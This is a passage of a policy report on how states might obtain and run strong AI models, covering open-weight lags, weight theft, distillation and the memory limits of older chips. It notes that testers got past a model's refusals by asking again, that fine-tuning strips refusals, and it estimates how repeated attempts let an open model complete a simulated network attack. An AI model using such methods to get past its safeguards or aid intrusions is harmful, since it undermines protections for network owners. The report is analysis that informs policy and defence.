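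Developers can weaken a model before they publish it. Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Mistral trained Large 4 to refuse malicious requests and measures a refusal rate of 96.6% on harmful cyber prompts. Refusals are the weaker protection, because fine-tuning can remove them cheaply. Sometimes fine-tuning isn't even necessary. When V4-Pro refused some tasks, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute just asked again a few times, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Missing knowledge is harder to restore, because the state has to find suitable examples and train the model on them.

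Companies may also stop releasing new open models. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the latest ones cost over $100 million each to train and asks whether companies would still give away a model that cost $10 billion.

### Stealing

Companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might steal them, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and defines five levels of security. Only the highest level would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND judged it out of reach at the time. A year later, companies were still not aiming for it. Anthropic's security standard, adopted in May 2025, was meant to protect against criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not against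 state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

The best-known losses of model weights have been leaks rather than espionage. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. A theft by a state would be much harder to detect, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an intelligence agency has no reason to publish what it took.

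The size of a large model's file makes it somewhat harder to steal. At eight bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which an intruder could copy out over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the company capped all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights at one megabit per second, the same copy would take three months, though the machines could still send users about 30,000 tokens of text a second. A cap would not stop an employee from carrying out the weights on a disk.

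### Distilling

A developer can distill a stronger model without breaking in to steal it, by sending it a large number of prompts and training a weaker model on the answers. The developer must already have the weaker model, so a state that can't pre-train one would use distillation to improve a downloaded model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Its statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, cited about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. Both American companies compete with the ones they accused. The Reuters review of Chinese military papers is separate evidence that armed forces use the method too.

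Distillation takes much less computing than pre-training. If each of the 16 million exchanges were 2,000 tokens long, they would total 32 billion tokens. Fine-tuning V4-Pro on all of them once would take about 9.4 × 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the number used to pre-train it. This fine-tuning would go undetected under an agreement designed to catch runs the size of V4-Pro's pre-training.

The weaker model can learn only from the answers the stronger one gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much worse at writing exploits than its general ability would predict. This is probably because closed models refuse most such requests, leaving few good answers to copy. Distillation may therefore transfer the least ability in the fields where an armed force most wants help. It also depends on access to the stronger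 model, which the company can cut off.

### How far behind the open models are

Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. They measure different things:

- Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete.
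- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares new open models with the scores that closed ones had reached earlier.
- *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public data from those with private data.
- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed V4-Pro across several fields, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

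| Ability | Evaluator | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
| General, V4-Pro only | CAISI, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
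| Hacking | UK AISI, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably the most informative part of the table. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are a better guide to how a model will do on new work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly argues from experience that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with the same scores.

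Scores on particular tasks vary even more. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's leading closed models. But human graders who compared code from Mistral Large 4 and Opus 5.5 without knowing which was which preferred Mistral's only 22% of the time.

A state that downloads the best open model should expect it to be three to ten months behind the best closed model on the market. The average gap in Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

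### When an older model is good enough

How much a lag of that size matters depends on what the model is used for. Some uses are absolute, meaning that the model's value doesn't depend on what models others have. For example, a model that can translate a captured maintenance manual is just as useful if the enemy has a better one. Other uses are relative, because the model has to beat an opponent who may have a better one. For example, a cyberattack fails if the defender has already used a model to find the flaw and then fixed it.

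A model that passes the threshold for an absolute use stays useful for it, and open models passed many such thresholds some time ago. Alibaba's hosted version of the smaller Qwen model in the table scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship in August 2025, scores 144.7, and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126. The larger Qwen has eleven times as many parameters and scores only about one point higher than the smaller one. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the differences between the two Qwen models and Claude Opus 4.1 mean little. A state with very little memory to spare could evidently run a model in the class of a 2025 flagship, since the smaller Qwen fits in 18 gigabytes at four bits per parameter.

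Agent work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, requires a more capable model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If that is right, a state that stopped collecting models in early 2025 would have models that are good at reading and translation, and one that stopped in late 2026 would also have models that are passable at programming.

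The most detailed evidence on relative uses is a joint British and American test of K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, models tried to develop exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none.

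The other exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking, had reached step 11.

However, an attacker who can try repeatedly could do more with K3 than its average results suggest. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 of them has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. An attempt uses up to 100 million tokens. If the model had to process all of them afresh, that would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 24 days on one of the slow chips from the earlier examples, so 22 of those chips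 could complete 22 attempts in less than a month. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had put there for attackers to find.

Open models also improved quickly after that test. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. A better model on the defender's side doesn't fully protect against this kind of attack, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw and target anyone who has not updated.

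Cyberattack is thus only partly a relative use. An attacker whose target is unmaintained needs only a model good enough to exploit known flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who argues that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. But the July results suggest that an attacker several months behind would struggle against a well-run military network. Defenders can use older models too. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI.

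### What the weights leave out

To run a model from its weights, someone has to write or obtain software that loads them onto chips, divides the work among the chips and serves many users at once. For an open model, most of this software is free. The K3.1 Pro download page gives the two commands that install vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, and start the model. Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of its infrastructure software with K3, and it tested K3 on chips from several vendors. But all of this software works only on chips it supports. A state that designed its own 28 nm processor would have to write the low-level code for it, then find and fix the errors that made the model's answers wrong.

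A thief would have more work to do, because closed models come with no public description of their design. A stolen file might be a trillion numbers with no explanation of how they fit together. An insider could take the code as well. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI datacentres. Companies also keep the sizes of their closed models secret, so a state with little computer memory would not know before the theft whether it could run the model.

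Agents also need tools, including a closed environment in which to run code, a way to search the user's own documents, and a program that passes results back to the model. The user has to provide the documents because a model's training data contains nothing about later events, and a general model's will contain little about a particular army's radios or abbreviations. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A state can fine-tune such a model without the recipe, but it can't reproduce the model or easily check what went into it.

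Building the missing parts therefore takes time and skilled staff more than computing. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested Mistral Large 4 on its own benchmark for finding security flaws in source code. According to a statement Mistral published, the model found about as high a share of the flaws as leading cyber models did, and Booz Allen valued being able to adapt it to its missions. A contractor of that kind has engineers who do such work every day, and a country without such engineers would get less from the same model.

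### Theft when progress stops

A stolen model normally loses its value quickly. Suppose someone had stolen GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By late April 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2, and anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. The thief would have had an advantage of about eight months over people who waited for a free model.

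Suppose a treaty had stopped all large training runs for ten years, starting in August 2025. Nobody would have trained GPT-5.5 or K2.6, so GPT-5 would have stayed close to the best model in the world, and stealing it would have given the thief an advantage for 120 months instead of eight. Thieves would also have had longer to try. An attacker with a 5% chance of success each year has a 40% chance of getting the weights within ten years, and under a freeze the weights are worth almost as much in the last year as in the first. A limit on training therefore raises the value of stealing weights, particularly for states that had no leading model when the limit began.

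How much a thief gains also depends on the gap between open and closed models on the day of the freeze. If progress had stopped on 3 December 2026, the best open model would have been 93 days behind by Raschka's measure. A thief who wanted a model for translation or staff work would have gained almost nothing by breaking into a laboratory. The gain would have been larger for hacking, where the lag is longer, and larger still if the thief had taken an unreleased model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld for security reasons.

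A freeze also helps defenders. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best models can find and fix flaws before everyone else gets similar tools. That lag is now a few months. If training stopped, defenders could keep searching their software for flaws with the same strong model for years, leaving fewer and fewer for an attacker with a stolen copy to find. This would not help systems that nobody updates.

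Frontier models would probably still improve somewhat if the treaty did not restrict fine-tuning. Mistral raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41% with three more weeks of reinforcement learning and no new pre-training. A stolen model would fall behind if its original owner kept improving it in this way and the thief did not. This example does not show how far such gains can go without large training runs.

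Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, would gradually raise the limit on AI capability. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but would not try to track down existing ones. The best downloadable model would then stay the same while closed models improved, so each year a thief would gain a larger advantage over someone who relied on downloadable ones. Plan A would also require datacentres to be very secure against cyberattack before they could pass inspection. A treaty that limited only training would leave that security to the companies, while their weights became more valuable to thieves.

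## Why does a chip's memory matter more than its process when a model writes text?

The slow chip in the earlier examples needed ten seconds of arithmetic to write a 1,000-token answer with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For every token, the chip also has to fetch 49 billion active weights from memory, or 24.5 gigabytes at four bits each. Two modules of DDR5, the current standard type of commodity DRAM, together supply about 102 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Fetching the weights therefore takes about a quarter of a second per token, or four minutes for the whole answer. That wait depends on the speed of the memory, so a newer manufacturing process for the chip would not shorten it.

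### How a model reads a prompt and writes an answer

A language model's weights are arranged in layers, and every token passes through all the layers in order. The main parts of each layer are attention, which relates the token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes the token by itself and holds most of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are inside the feed-forward blocks.

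During prefill, the model already has the whole prompt, so the chip can work on all its tokens together. For a 1,000-token prompt:

1. The chip reads the first layer's weights from memory and applies them to all 1,000 tokens.
2. It stores some intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, because attention will need them later. This store is the KV cache.
3. It does the same for every other layer. After the last one, the model predicts the first token of its answer.

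Decode then produces the rest of the answer:

1. The chip takes the newest token and reads the first layer's weights again, this time for one token only.
2. It reads the KV cache to relate the new token to all the earlier ones, and adds the new token's keys and values.
3. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, and the chip goes back to the first layer.

The chip cannot simply write ten tokens at once, because each depends on the one before. A weight fetched from memory is therefore used for 1,000 tokens in prefill but only one in decode. In Alibaba's Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system for AI chips.

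AI chips suit prefill better than decode, partly because designers have usually made inference chips by scaling down training chips, and prefill resembles training (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Ma and Patterson both work at Google, which designs its own AI chips.

### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a job. They need to know the job's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the rule:

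- Attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The intensity at which it levels off is called the ridge point, and it equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. Jobs with lower intensity are memory-bound, because the arithmetic units wait for data, and jobs with higher intensity are compute-bound.

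A four-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations, so writing text for one user takes about 4 operations per byte read. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3,350 GB/s, so it reaches its peak speed only at 591 or more operations per byte (its ridge point). At 4 operations per byte, its memory can supply enough weights for only 13.4 trillion operations per second (3,350 billion × 4), or 0.7% of the peak. The slow chip sustains 10 trillion operations per second, so with an H100's memory it could write text for one user about three quarters as fast as the H100.

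| Chip | Process | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Share of arithmetic that one stream can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 3 nm | 758 | 0.5% |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm class | 591 | 0.7% |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 139 | 2.9% |
| Skymizer HTX-301 | 28 nm | 36 | 11% |

Rubin's ridge point comes from *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), and the V100's comes from its published specifications. The H100 and HTX-301 figures come from *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026). The HTX-301 is a Taiwanese AI processor that uses commodity DDR5 memory, and its maker helped Yuan and Long with its specifications. The figures use 16-bit speeds for the two older chips and 8-bit speeds for the two newer ones, which exaggerates the difference by about a factor of two. Even so, the 28 nm chip can do nine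 times as much arithmetic as a single stream can use.

Measurements on real systems agree with the model. Eight H100s running DeepSeek-R1 reach about 0.6% of their peak arithmetic speed, and about 0.03% when they serve only one user, according to benchmarks that Yuan and Long collected.

Prefill usually has an intensity above the ridge point, so it is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. With a 1,000-token prompt and a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the intensity is about 4,000. It is lower for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so an average expert handles only 31 of the 1,000 tokens, and the intensity for its weights is about 125. This is below the H100's ridge point but above that of the 28 nm HTX-301. Memory may therefore limit the H100 during part of a short prefill, while the HTX-301 is still limited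 by arithmetic.

### The ceiling on writing speed

When decode is memory-bound, a simple division gives the highest speed a single stream can reach:

- Tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, which take up 18.5 gigabytes at four bits each. One HTX-301 chip has a memory bandwidth of 102 GB/s, so its ceiling is 102 / 18.5, or about 5.5 tokens per second. The table gives the ceilings for five models at three bandwidths: 102 GB/s for one HTX-301, 819 GB/s for eight of them together, and 3,350 GB/s for an H100. A single stack of HBM3, the H100's type of high-bandwidth memory, can also deliver at most 819 GB/s. The H100 has five stacks, which run somewhat below that maximum.

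| Model, at 4 bits per weight | Read per token | Ceiling at 102 GB/s | Ceiling at 819 GB/s | Ceiling at 3,350 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 70 billion parameters | 35 GB | 2.9 tokens/s | 23 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 49 billion active | 24.5 GB | 4.2 | 33 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 37 billion active | 18.5 GB | 5.5 | 44 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, 13 billion active | 6.5 GB | 16 | 126 | 515 |
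| Smaller Qwen 3.5, 3 billion active | 1.5 GB | 68 | 546 | 2,233 |

People read at roughly five tokens per second, so 5.5 tokens per second is just about tolerable for someone reading the answer as it appears. The wait is much worse with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. A 10,000-token chain would take half an hour at 5.5 tokens per second and 55 seconds at 181.

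These ceilings assume that the weights fit in the chip's memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 gigabytes in practice and an H100 has 80, so the figure of 181 tokens per second describes a hypothetical H100 with five times the memory. A real H100 could fetch the weights from its host computer's memory, but *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of decode, points out that the link between the two would then set the speed. An H100's link carries about 64 GB/s, which allows 3.5 tokens per second. A single 28 nm chip with 102 GB/s of memory bandwidth and enough DDR5 to hold the model would be faster.

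The usual solution is to divide the model among several chips, which combines their memory and bandwidth. The chips must then exchange small messages repeatedly for every token, and Ma and Patterson find that the delay on each message matters more than the capacity of the links. These delays are one reason real speeds are lower than the ceilings. For eight HTX-301 chips serving one user, Yuan and Long give about 16 tokens per second, against a ceiling of 44.

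### Batching

A chip that runs several streams together, which is called batching, can read each weight once and use it for all of them. This multiplies the arithmetic intensity by the number of streams. With the dense 70-billion-parameter model, one 28 nm HTX-301 chip could generate at most 2.9 tokens per second for a single user, or 26 in total for nine users with the same memory traffic. At nine streams the intensity reaches 36, the chip's ridge point, so a tenth user would slow everyone down. An H100 reaches its ridge point at 148 streams, with a total of about 14,000 tokens per second. It is 33 times as fast as the HTX-301 with one user, and more than 500 times as fast when both chips are full. Older chips therefore compare worst when they serve dense models to many people.

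Batching helps mixture-of-experts models much less than dense ones, because different tokens need different experts. DeepSeek-R1 reads 18.5 gigabytes per token. Yuan and Long estimate that about 8 of those are weights that every token uses, and about 10 belong to experts chosen for that token. Two streams can share the 8 gigabytes but will rarely need the same experts, so batching them reduces the data read per token to about 14.5 gigabytes. A dense model that reads 18.5 gigabytes per token would drop to 9.25.

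With more streams, some choose the same experts. If 32 streams choose their experts evenly and independently, they will use about 64% of the experts at each step, and the reading per token falls to about 6.8 gigabytes. The dense model would need only 0.6 gigabytes per token.

An H100 would therefore need about 4,700 simultaneous users of DeepSeek-R1 to keep its arithmetic units busy, 32 times as many as with a dense model. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 chips and serves thousands of users together, which raises its use of the chips' arithmetic capacity to 20–25% of the peak. An organisation with a few dozen users cannot do this, so most of an H100's arithmetic capacity would go unused. By the same calculation, a 28 nm chip with a ridge point of 36 would stay memory-bound up to nearly 300 users. The best open models are now mixtures of experts, which favours chips with weak arithmetic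 as long as they have enough memory to hold all the experts.

A single stream can get some of the benefit of batching through speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the weights, so a dense model can exceed the ceilings in the table. The gain is smaller with a mixture-of-experts model because the predicted tokens may use different experts.

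### The KV cache

Decode also has to read the KV cache for every new token, and the cache grows with the conversation. Patel and Singh calculate its size, with 16-bit numbers, as:

- Bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2.

The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last is for the two bytes in a 16-bit number. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, so each token adds about 0.33 megabytes to the cache. A conversation of 4,096 tokens adds 1.3 gigabytes, which is small next to the 35 gigabytes of weights. At about 131,000 tokens, the cache reaches 42.9 gigabytes. The chip then has to read 78 gigabytes of weights and cache for each token it writes, and at 102 GB/s its maximum speed falls from 2.9 tokens per second to 1.3.

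Each stream has its own cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache the chip must read per stream. Large batches also run out of memory. An H100 that holds the 70-billion-parameter model has 45 gigabytes left over, enough for about 33 conversations of 4,096 tokens. Using all of the chip's arithmetic capacity would take 148 streams, which fit only if the conversations are shorter than about 900 tokens.

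Developers have greatly reduced the size of the cache since the first large models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, would need 19.3 gigabytes of cache for the conversation that needs 1.3 gigabytes with Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's models compress keys and values jointly, which shrinks the cache to roughly a tenth of what GPT-3's method would need. Other recent open models limit how much of the earlier text they use. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, 50 of the 60 layers use only the last 1,024 tokens, according to Tschand and colleagues. Developers made these changes to serve long documents cheaply on modern chips, but they help a chip with slow memory just as much.

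### Quantisation

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them. At 16 bits per weight, the dense 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, and its ceiling at 102 GB/s is 0.7 tokens per second. At four bits, it takes up 35 gigabytes and the ceiling is 2.9 tokens per second. All the ceilings in the table depend on this fourfold reduction in size.

Simple rounding would damage the model, so engineers use methods that limit the errors. GPTQ rounds the weights in groups, adjusting the remaining weights after each group to compensate. It can compress a 175-billion-parameter model to three or four bits per weight in a few hours on a graphics chip, with little loss of accuracy. AWQ protects the small share of weights that affect the output most. The intermediate values that pass between layers are harder to compress, because in large models a few of them are around a hundred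 times bigger than the rest.

For this reason, systems often store weights in 4 bits but calculate in 8 or 16. An older chip with only 16-bit arithmetic can do this too, by expanding each weight to 16 bits just before multiplying. This makes decode up to four times as fast because the chip reads fewer bytes. It does little to speed up prefill, which still requires the same number of multiplications.

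### What an older process costs

Chips made on an older process fit fewer arithmetic units per square millimetre. *Defying Moore*, an article that argues for building AI chips at 12 nm, compares the area and power of the same circuit at five nodes. Its figures stop at 16 nm, so the last column adds rough estimates from *Switching Energy Estimates* of the energy it takes to read one bit from a register. Registers are the small storage next to the arithmetic units. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule, and a femtojoule (fJ) is a thousandth of a picojoule.

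| Process | Area (12 nm = 1) | Power (12 nm = 1) | Energy per bit read from a register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | – | – | 2.5–3.5 fJ |
| 16 nm | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.8–2.3 fJ |
| 12 nm | 1 | 1 | 1.8–2.3 fJ |
| 7 nm | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.9–1.2 fJ |
| 5 nm | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.9–1.2 fJ |
| 3 nm | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.6–0.8 fJ |

Circuits at newer nodes also switch faster. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 3 nm chip can fit 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area as a 12 nm chip and run it 2.2 times as fast, giving it about 14.5 times the throughput per unit of area. A 28 nm chip would be further behind. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) compares small research chips, including a 28 nm one that delivers 0.75 trillion 8-bit operations per second per square millimetre and two 5 nm ones that deliver 2.7 trillion and 11.7 trillion.

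The spread between the two 5 nm chips shows how much depends on design. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) also attributes most of the thousandfold increase in its chips' inference speed over ten years to design. Smaller number formats account for a factor of about 16, and instructions that do more work at once, such as matrix instructions, for about 12.5. The move from 28 nm to 5 nm accounts for a factor of only 2.5. This probably understates the value of the process, because the original 28 nm chip had 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, and much of the newer circuitry would not have fitted on the older chip. But a state designing a 28 nm chip today could use the smaller formats and matrix instructions from the start.

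Older processes also use more energy per operation, but in decode the memory uses far more energy than the arithmetic. The standard estimates for 45 nm chips were published in 2014 by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz. Patel and Singh cite his figure of 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for fetching 64 bits from DRAM, or 160 to 325 pJ per byte. According to Dally, a 16-bit multiplication and addition at 45 nm together take about 1.5 pJ. For modern chips, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a single 16-bit operation at about 0.15 pJ. Ma and Patterson list the power and bandwidth of current memory types, and dividing power by bandwidth gives the energy per byte. The table applies these figures to one DeepSeek-R1 token, which takes 74 billion operations and 18.5 gigabytes of memory reads.

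| Part of the work | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on a modern process | 0.01 joules |
| Arithmetic at 45 nm | 0.06 joules |
| Reading from HBM4, the newest stacked memory | 0.45 joules |
| Reading from LPDDR5, the memory in phones | 1.1 joules |
| Reading from DDR5 | 4.4 joules |

Going back to a 45 nm process adds about 0.05 joules per token, while swapping HBM4 for DDR5 adds about 4 joules. The table leaves out the energy used by fetching instructions, moving data across the chip and leakage, all of which are worse on older chips. Of these, fetching instructions matters least if the chip is well designed. Dally estimates that instruction overhead takes about 20 times as much energy as a single multiply-and-add, but only about a fifth as much as an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers.

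Memory has also improved more than the rest of the chip, mainly through packaging. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) summarises a 2021 paper on Google's TPU chips by Norman Jouppi and colleagues at the company. The paper found that between 45 nm and 7 nm, operations on the chip became 2.6 times as efficient on average, while access to DRAM became 6.3 times as efficient because of HBM.

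The same comparison shows that on-chip memory, called SRAM, has shrunk more slowly than logic. An older chip still has room for less SRAM, but this barely slows decode. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which eight times as much shared SRAM sped up decode by 0.7%. A fourfold increase sped up prefill by 11%. A large model's weights are far too big for one chip's SRAM anyway. Groq, an American company, built chips that kept everything in SRAM, but each had only 230 megabytes, so DeepSeek-R1 would fill about 1,700 of them.

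An older chip's most serious handicap may be its connection to memory. An HBM stack delivered 128 GB/s in 2013, 307 in 2016, 819 in 2022 and 2,048 in 2026, and a processor needs matching circuits to use each generation. Some of these circuits can be built on older processes. AMD sold a 28 nm graphics chip with four first-generation HBM stacks in 2015, and HBM2 connections exist at 16 nm. A state that can get HBM2 and package it could give a 12 nm chip several hundred GB/s or more, as Nvidia did with the V100.

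A state without HBM would need 66 DDR5 modules to match the bandwidth of one H100. The modules alone would use about 790 watts, more than the 700 watts the entire H100 uses. No single chip has room around its edge for that many connections, so the state would have to spread the modules over dozens of chips. LPDDR5 would provide the same bandwidth for about 200 watts, but with a quarter of the capacity per module.

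### How much each phase loses

Simulations that change one part of a chip at a time confirm that prefill depends on arithmetic and decode on memory. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, cut an H100's bandwidth by 40% and found that prefill took only 17% longer. Atmer and colleagues varied the clock speed of a 45 nm chip with 2,048 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Prefill kept getting faster up to their maximum of 1,400 MHz, but decode stopped improving between 400 and 600 MHz. Dally gave an H100 ten times its bandwidth and found that it could serve a 20-billion-parameter model 8.9 times as fast when each user had to receive a token every 20 milliseconds.

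If the memory stays the same, an older process slows decode very little. In *Defying Moore*'s formula, a newer node speeds up arithmetic the most, work held back by short delays on the chip somewhat less, and reading from memory not at all. For a language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic and 10% on such delays, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the whole job at most 2.9 times as fast. The 64% comes from BERT, a model that reads text but does not write it. In Atmer and colleagues' simulation, arithmetic took up less than 20% of decode time. With 20% for arithmetic and the rest for memory, the formula gives a speed-up of just 1.2 times.

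In practice, a state limited to 28 nm would probably have slower memory too. The next table compares the theoretical ceilings of one HTX-301 chip and one H100 for DeepSeek-R1, using 16-bit arithmetic and assuming each has enough memory to hold the model.

| | HTX-301 chip (28 nm, DDR5) | H100 (5 nm class, HBM3) | H100's advantage per chip | H100's advantage per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 41 watts | 700 watts | – | – |
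| Reading a prompt | 50 tokens/s | 13,400 tokens/s | 270 times | 16 times |
| Writing for one user | 5.5 tokens/s | 181 tokens/s | 33 times | 2 times |

Comparing the chips per watt is fairer because the H100 is much larger. Per watt, the H100 writes about 2 times as fast as the 28 nm chip and reads about 16 times as fast, or about 30 times if it uses 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 reads about 74 times as fast as it writes. The 28 nm chip reads only 9 times as fast as it writes, so it spends most of its time reading once a prompt is more than nine times as long as the answer.

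## What have chips made on older processes achieved?

The ceilings for the HTX-301 and the H100 are theoretical, and real systems fall short of their ceilings by very different amounts. Two older-node computers have run the same small language model, one at 85% of its ceiling and the other at 3%. The table lists the older-node chips with the best public records.

| Chip | Process | Memory and bandwidth | Power | Best-documented result | Basis |
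|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v1 (2015) | 28 nm | 8 GB DDR3, 34 GB/s | 40 W in use | 15–30 times as fast as rival chips on Google's own networks | Measured |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 16 or 32 GB HBM2, 900 GB/s | 300 W | Trained GPT-3 | In actual use |
| Nvidia T4 (2018) | 12 nm | 16 GB GDDR6, 320 GB/s | 70 W | At most 91 tokens/s with a 7-billion-parameter model | Calculated ceiling |
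| Groq LPU (2020) | 14 nm | 0.23 GB SRAM, 80,000 GB/s | A few hundred W | 241 tokens/s per user with Llama 2 70B, on hundreds of chips | Measured |
| Xilinx Alveo U280 | 16 nm | 8 GB HBM2, 460 GB/s | 45 W | About 55 tokens/s with LLaMA2-7B | Reported by its developers |
| Xilinx KV260 | 16 nm | 4 GB DDR4, 19.2 GB/s | 6.6 W | 4.9 tokens/s with LLaMA2-7B | Speed measured, power estimated |
| Hong Kong research chip (2026) | 55 nm | 8 MB ReRAM per chip, plus LPDDR3 | About 2 W for four | 17.8 tokens/s with LLaMA2-7B, on four chips | Partly modelled |
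| Skymizer HTX-301 (2026) | 28 nm | 32 or 64 GB DDR5, 102 GB/s | 41 W | 20.3 tokens/s for each of two streams with DeepSeek-R1, on 16 chips | Rated |

### Google's first TPU

Google put its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) into its datacentres in 2015 to run neural networks for services such as search and translation. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google described the chip in a 2017 paper. It had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers, which together could perform 92 trillion operations per second. On six networks that Google used heavily, it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel server processor and an Nvidia K80 graphics chip, and it did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The TPU and the K80 were both 28 nm chips, so the TPU's advantage over the K80 came from its design.

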